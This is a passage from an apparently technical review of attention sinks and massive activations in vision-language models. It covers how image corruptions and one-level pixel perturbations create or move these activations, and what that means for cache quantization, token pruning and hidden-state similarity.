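Yoo and colleagues studied sinks, mostly on text tokens, in two models that process video and audio. When they set the largest value in each sink's key to zero, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on one benchmark and from 54.1% to 48.6% on another. They conclude that the keys carry meaningful information. But the edit also removed most of the attention to the sinks, so accuracy may have fallen only because the model lost a place to put that attention. When they instead let the sinks attend to later tokens, which gave the sinks more content, accuracy rose by no more than 0.25 points in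 any of four tests.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on encoder-born sinks by moving them to the front of the image sequence, where all the other image tokens could attend to them. MathVista scores rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points in InternVL2.5-4B, Phi-3.5-Vision, DeepSeek-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D, or 4 to 18 more correct answers out of 1,000. On TextVQA, which requires reading small details, three of the four models lost between 0.3 and 1.2 points. These results fit the idea that sinks help more with general questions than with details, but the changes are small, and moving the same number of ordinary tokens might have had a similar effect.

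## How small changes to an image create, move or remove the extreme values

A massive activation on an image token can appear, disappear or move to another token when the image changes slightly, whereas the text sink's massive activation appears at the same position, with almost the same value, in every prompt. Ngnawé and colleagues tested the effect of image changes in the ten models that have massive activations on image tokens, first with common image corruptions and then with tiny changes designed to cause these effects.

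### Six common corruptions

The experiment used 200 yes-or-no questions from POPE, with each question's image altered in six ways: strong Gaussian noise, shot noise (the graininess of a photograph taken in low light), blur, heavy JPEG compression, increased brightness, and contrast cut to a tenth.

Across 12,000 comparisons between an original image and an altered one, the alteration created a massive activation in 3,152 and removed one in 476. About half of the originals had a massive activation, so there were about as many chances to remove one as to create one. The alteration created one in about 53% of the comparisons where the original had none, and removed it in about 8% of those where the original had one.

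The table combines the six corruptions for each model. The "created" and "removed" rates are calculated from the published counts. The "moved" figures are ranges over the six corruptions, for questions with a massive activation both before and after the corruption.

| Model | Original images with one | Created, where there was none | Removed, where there was one | Moved to another token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
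| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68% | 81% | 5% | 85–99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8% | 46% | 28% | 86–100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41% | 58% | 35% | 93–100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50% | 80% | 7% | 6–14% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 16% | 36% | 35% | 42–93% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60% | 77% | 8% | 84–98% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 59% | 67% | 8% | 63–92% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 4% | 33% | 40% | 57–100% |
| Molmo2-8B | 100% | – | 0% | 96–100% |
| Pixtral-12B | 100% | – | Under 1% | 2–20% |

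Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained massive activations most readily, and InternVL3.5-38B gained them least readily. InternVL3.5-38B also had the highest removal rate, but only seven of its 200 questions had a massive activation before the image was changed. Qwen3-VL-32B had the most losses, with 168 over the six corruptions.

The share of questions with a massive activation can stay nearly constant even when many individual questions gain or lose one. Brightening the images lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's share only from 41% to 39%, but 39 questions gained a massive activation and 43 lost one. Some of this instability is unrelated to the image, since switching to another software implementation of attention changed the result for 35 of this model's 200 questions.

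The rounding differences between the two implementations can have such a large effect because they change how well a token aligns with the trigger direction. For the questions that changed in Qwen3-VL-4B, the best-aligned image token typically had a cosine of 0.38 with that direction in the run with a massive activation and 0.04 in the other. The response grows with the square of the cosine, so it differs roughly 90-fold between the two runs.

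Whether a massive activation stays in place when the image changes slightly seems to depend on how early the model selects the token that carries it. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Pixtral-12B, where the activation rarely moved after such changes, swapping two tokens' vectors at the input made it move with the swapped vector on 85% and 100% of images, respectively. In the three Qwen3-VL models, where it nearly always moved after small image changes, it followed the swapped vector on only 15% to 35% of images. Molmo2-8B's figure may overstate the movement, because the model usually has about seven massive activations per image and the largest is only about 1.1 times the second, so a small change can easily alter which one is largest.

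Most of these corruptions are not small. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.45 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and it lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 22 points. It created a massive activation in 81% of the cases that originally had none, more often than any other corruption. Brightening did so in 24% and lowered accuracy by at most 5.5 points. When the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the share of questions with a massive activation rose from 49.5% to 66% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B but fell slightly in InternVL3.5-8B.

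The exact rates also depend on the set-up. With noise of 0.45, InternVL3.5-4B had massive activations on 87% of questions in one run and 54.5% in another.

None of the fifteen other models developed a massive activation at any noise level. But the test can't show whether the weaker sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B move, because they never meet the strict definition.

### Changing each pixel by one level

Image files usually store each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Ngnawé and colleagues looked for changes of at most one level per number, which people cannot normally see, that would create or remove a massive activation. They needed full access to the model's weights. In simplified form, they searched for the change $\delta$ that solves

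$$\max_{|\delta|\le 1/255}\ \pm\Big[\max_i c_i(x+\delta)+\tfrac{1}{1000}\min\big\{\max_i v_i(x+\delta),\,2000\big\}\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the image with its values scaled to between 0 and 1, $c_i$ is the cosine between image token $i$ and the trigger direction as the token enters the switch block, and $v_i$ is the token's value in the sink dimension after that block, with the sign chosen so that massive activations are positive. The plus sign is used to create a massive activation and the minus sign to remove one. The first term guides the search before a massive activation exists, and the second takes effect once the block starts to produce one. The version used in the actual search replaces the maximum over tokens with a smooth approximation, so that several tokens can be adjusted at once.

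The search moved every pixel value a quarter of a level at a time and stopped as soon as the massive activation appeared or disappeared. Successful searches typically took six steps. The search did not use the model's answer. The table shows the results for up to 40 images in each direction.

| Model | Created | Removed | Same yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 95% | 99% |
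| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Pixtral-12B | – | 100% | 95% |

A change of one level was enough in nine of the ten models. The exception, Molmo2-8B, needed larger changes, probably because the search has to suppress about seven massive activations at once. Four levels removed them on 88% of images, and eight levels removed them on 98%. In Pixtral-12B, the search removed the massive activation on 80% of images within 60 steps and on all of them within 600. Pixtral-12B has no "created" figure because nearly every image already has a massive activation.

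The massive activations that the search created were fragile. When the researchers reran the 38 successful Qwen3-VL-8B images with slightly different software, five no longer had a massive activation.

### What the unchanged answers show

In one example, InternVL3.5-14B answers "cheese" to a question about a photograph. Changing each pixel value by at most one level raises the largest magnitude ratio on any image token from 204 to 19,628, but the model still answers "cheese".

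Earlier experiments had shown that most models answer much the same after researchers prevent massive activations inside the network. These results show that a massive activation can also appear where there was none without changing the answer. The link between the extreme values and a model's short answers is therefore weak.

The corruption test also supports this, although many answers changed too. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, blurring created massive activations on 100 of the 101 questions that had none, but changed only about 20 of the 200 answers. So the answer stayed the same on at least about 80 of the questions that gained a massive activation.

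Where accuracy did fall, the massive activations were probably not the cause. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the one-level pixel changes that created them lowered accuracy on 40 images from 88% to 78%. When Ngnawé and colleagues ran the model on the same altered images but prevented the massive activations, accuracy stayed at 78%.

The evidence is weaker for longer outputs. Yes-or-no answers hardly change even after much larger interventions, so their stability is only a weak test. On short-answer questions, the pixel changes shifted accuracy by 0.6 to 4.9 points. The largest drop was in InternVL3.5-4B, from 63.8% to 58.9%. Caption scores (CIDEr) changed by between −0.10 and +0.11, though a similar score doesn't mean that the model wrote the same caption. These figures compare only original and altered images, so random pixel changes of the same size might have had a similar effect.

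In Pixtral-12B, massive activations seem to affect captions. Removing them with pixel changes of up to four levels raised the caption score from 0.123 to 0.234. Preventing them inside the network also raised the score. The two methods have little in common except their effect on massive activations, so the improvements are less likely to be a coincidence.

### Choosing which tokens to store precisely

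Several efficiency methods assume that sinks stay in the same position. Su and colleagues' survey describes the common idea as permanently keeping "a small set of stable attention anchors". This suits the text sink, but not an image sink that moves when the picture gets brighter.

One such method protects sinks in the key-value cache, where a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them for each new word. Quantization saves memory by storing these numbers with fewer bits, but rounding the sinks' keys and values can make the model's predictions much worse. *KVSink* (Su and Yuan, 2025) finds the sinks by looking for the largest values in one sink dimension, after the layer where massive activations first appear, and keeps those tokens at full precision. With a two-bit cache, protecting five tokens this way cut LLaMA-2-13B's perplexity from 16.26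 to 5.10, close to the uncompressed model's 4.57.

When Ngnawé and colleagues brightened the images for Qwen3-VL-4B, the massive activation moved on 85% of the questions that had one both before and after. This could matter for software that processes video from a fixed camera, keeping the image sink at full precision and rounding other tokens to two bits. To save time, a developer might have the software find the sink in the first frame and protect the same position in every later frame. If a change in daylight had the same effect as the brightening, the software would usually protect an ordinary token and round the new sink to two bits.

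KVSink avoids this mistake because it searches each prompt separately, but it could still miss image sinks because it searches after only one layer, which Su and Yuan chose from tests on text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, massive activations appear on image tokens ten blocks later than on text, so KVSink would find the text sink and fill its other four places with more or less arbitrary tokens. *AKVQ-VL* (2025), which is designed for vision-language models, also uses massive activations to choose which tokens to store precisely, so it too depends on checking the right layer.

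It is unclear how much such errors would matter, since most models give nearly the same short answers without their image sinks. Measuring attention directly would avoid them. *LiveVLM* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the cache for video by keeping the image tokens that receive the most attention from recent image tokens, and updates the selection as new frames arrive. It used LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has no massive activations on photographs, so a search for extreme values might have found no tokens to keep.

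### Pruning and activation quantization

Pruning methods discard image tokens to save computation, and they differ in how much they rely on the language model's extreme values. *SinkPruner* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ranks tokens by their norm in the vision encoder and merges the top 1% (six of LLaVA-1.5's 576) into one. A massive activation that moves inside the language model doesn't affect this step, but changes to the image might also alter which tokens have high norms in the encoder.

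*Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (2026) analyses pruning by sorting tokens into groups, and uses Kang and colleagues' threshold of 20 to identify sinks that arise in the language model. If a sink moves from one token to another, both tokens change groups even though the scene has not changed. *CAPA* (2026) instead combines each token's attention with the size of its value vector, which is closer to what the token adds to the output in that run.

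Massive activations cause a different problem when a model also rounds its hidden states. Four bits allow 16 levels. If these are spread from −6,000 to 6,000, they are 800 apart, and an ordinary value such as 5 becomes zero. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this by setting the sink tokens to zero and later inserting average keys and values collected in advance from 64 sample texts. With four-bit rounding, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.31 using this method and 5,860 using simple rounding.

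Sample images would be less reliable than sample texts for choosing settings. InternVL3.5-38B has a massive activation on only 1.7% of ordinary photographs, so a random set of 64 would contain none about a third of the time. Strong noise raises the share to 61%. Settings based on clean photographs would then have to handle extreme values that were absent from the sample. Chen and colleagues tested their method on language models and vision encoders, but not on the two combined.

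### Comparing hidden states

Researchers often compare two inputs by averaging a model's hidden states for each and computing the cosine similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one early token made this similarity about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs. Leaving out the first token fixed this.

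When images are compared by their average token vectors, a massive activation can make nearly identical images look different or unrelated images look similar. Suppose the average of an image's 256 token vectors has length 10. A massive activation of 6,000 on one token adds about 23 to that average in the sink dimension. If a tiny pixel change creates this activation, the cosine similarity between the original and altered photographs is only about 0.39. Two unrelated photographs that both have the activation would score about 0.85, even if their averages were otherwise perpendicular.

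When a massive activation moves from one token to another, the average hardly changes, but a token-by-token comparison is misleading because both tokens seem to have changed completely. Ngnawé and colleagues note that extreme values can also distort searches for directions that represent a concept, including the direction that safety researchers associate with a model's refusals.

Leaving out a fixed token position doesn't reliably exclude massive activations in images, because they can occur on almost any token. Researchers can instead leave out the sink dimensions, or check every image for massive activations before comparing its hidden states.
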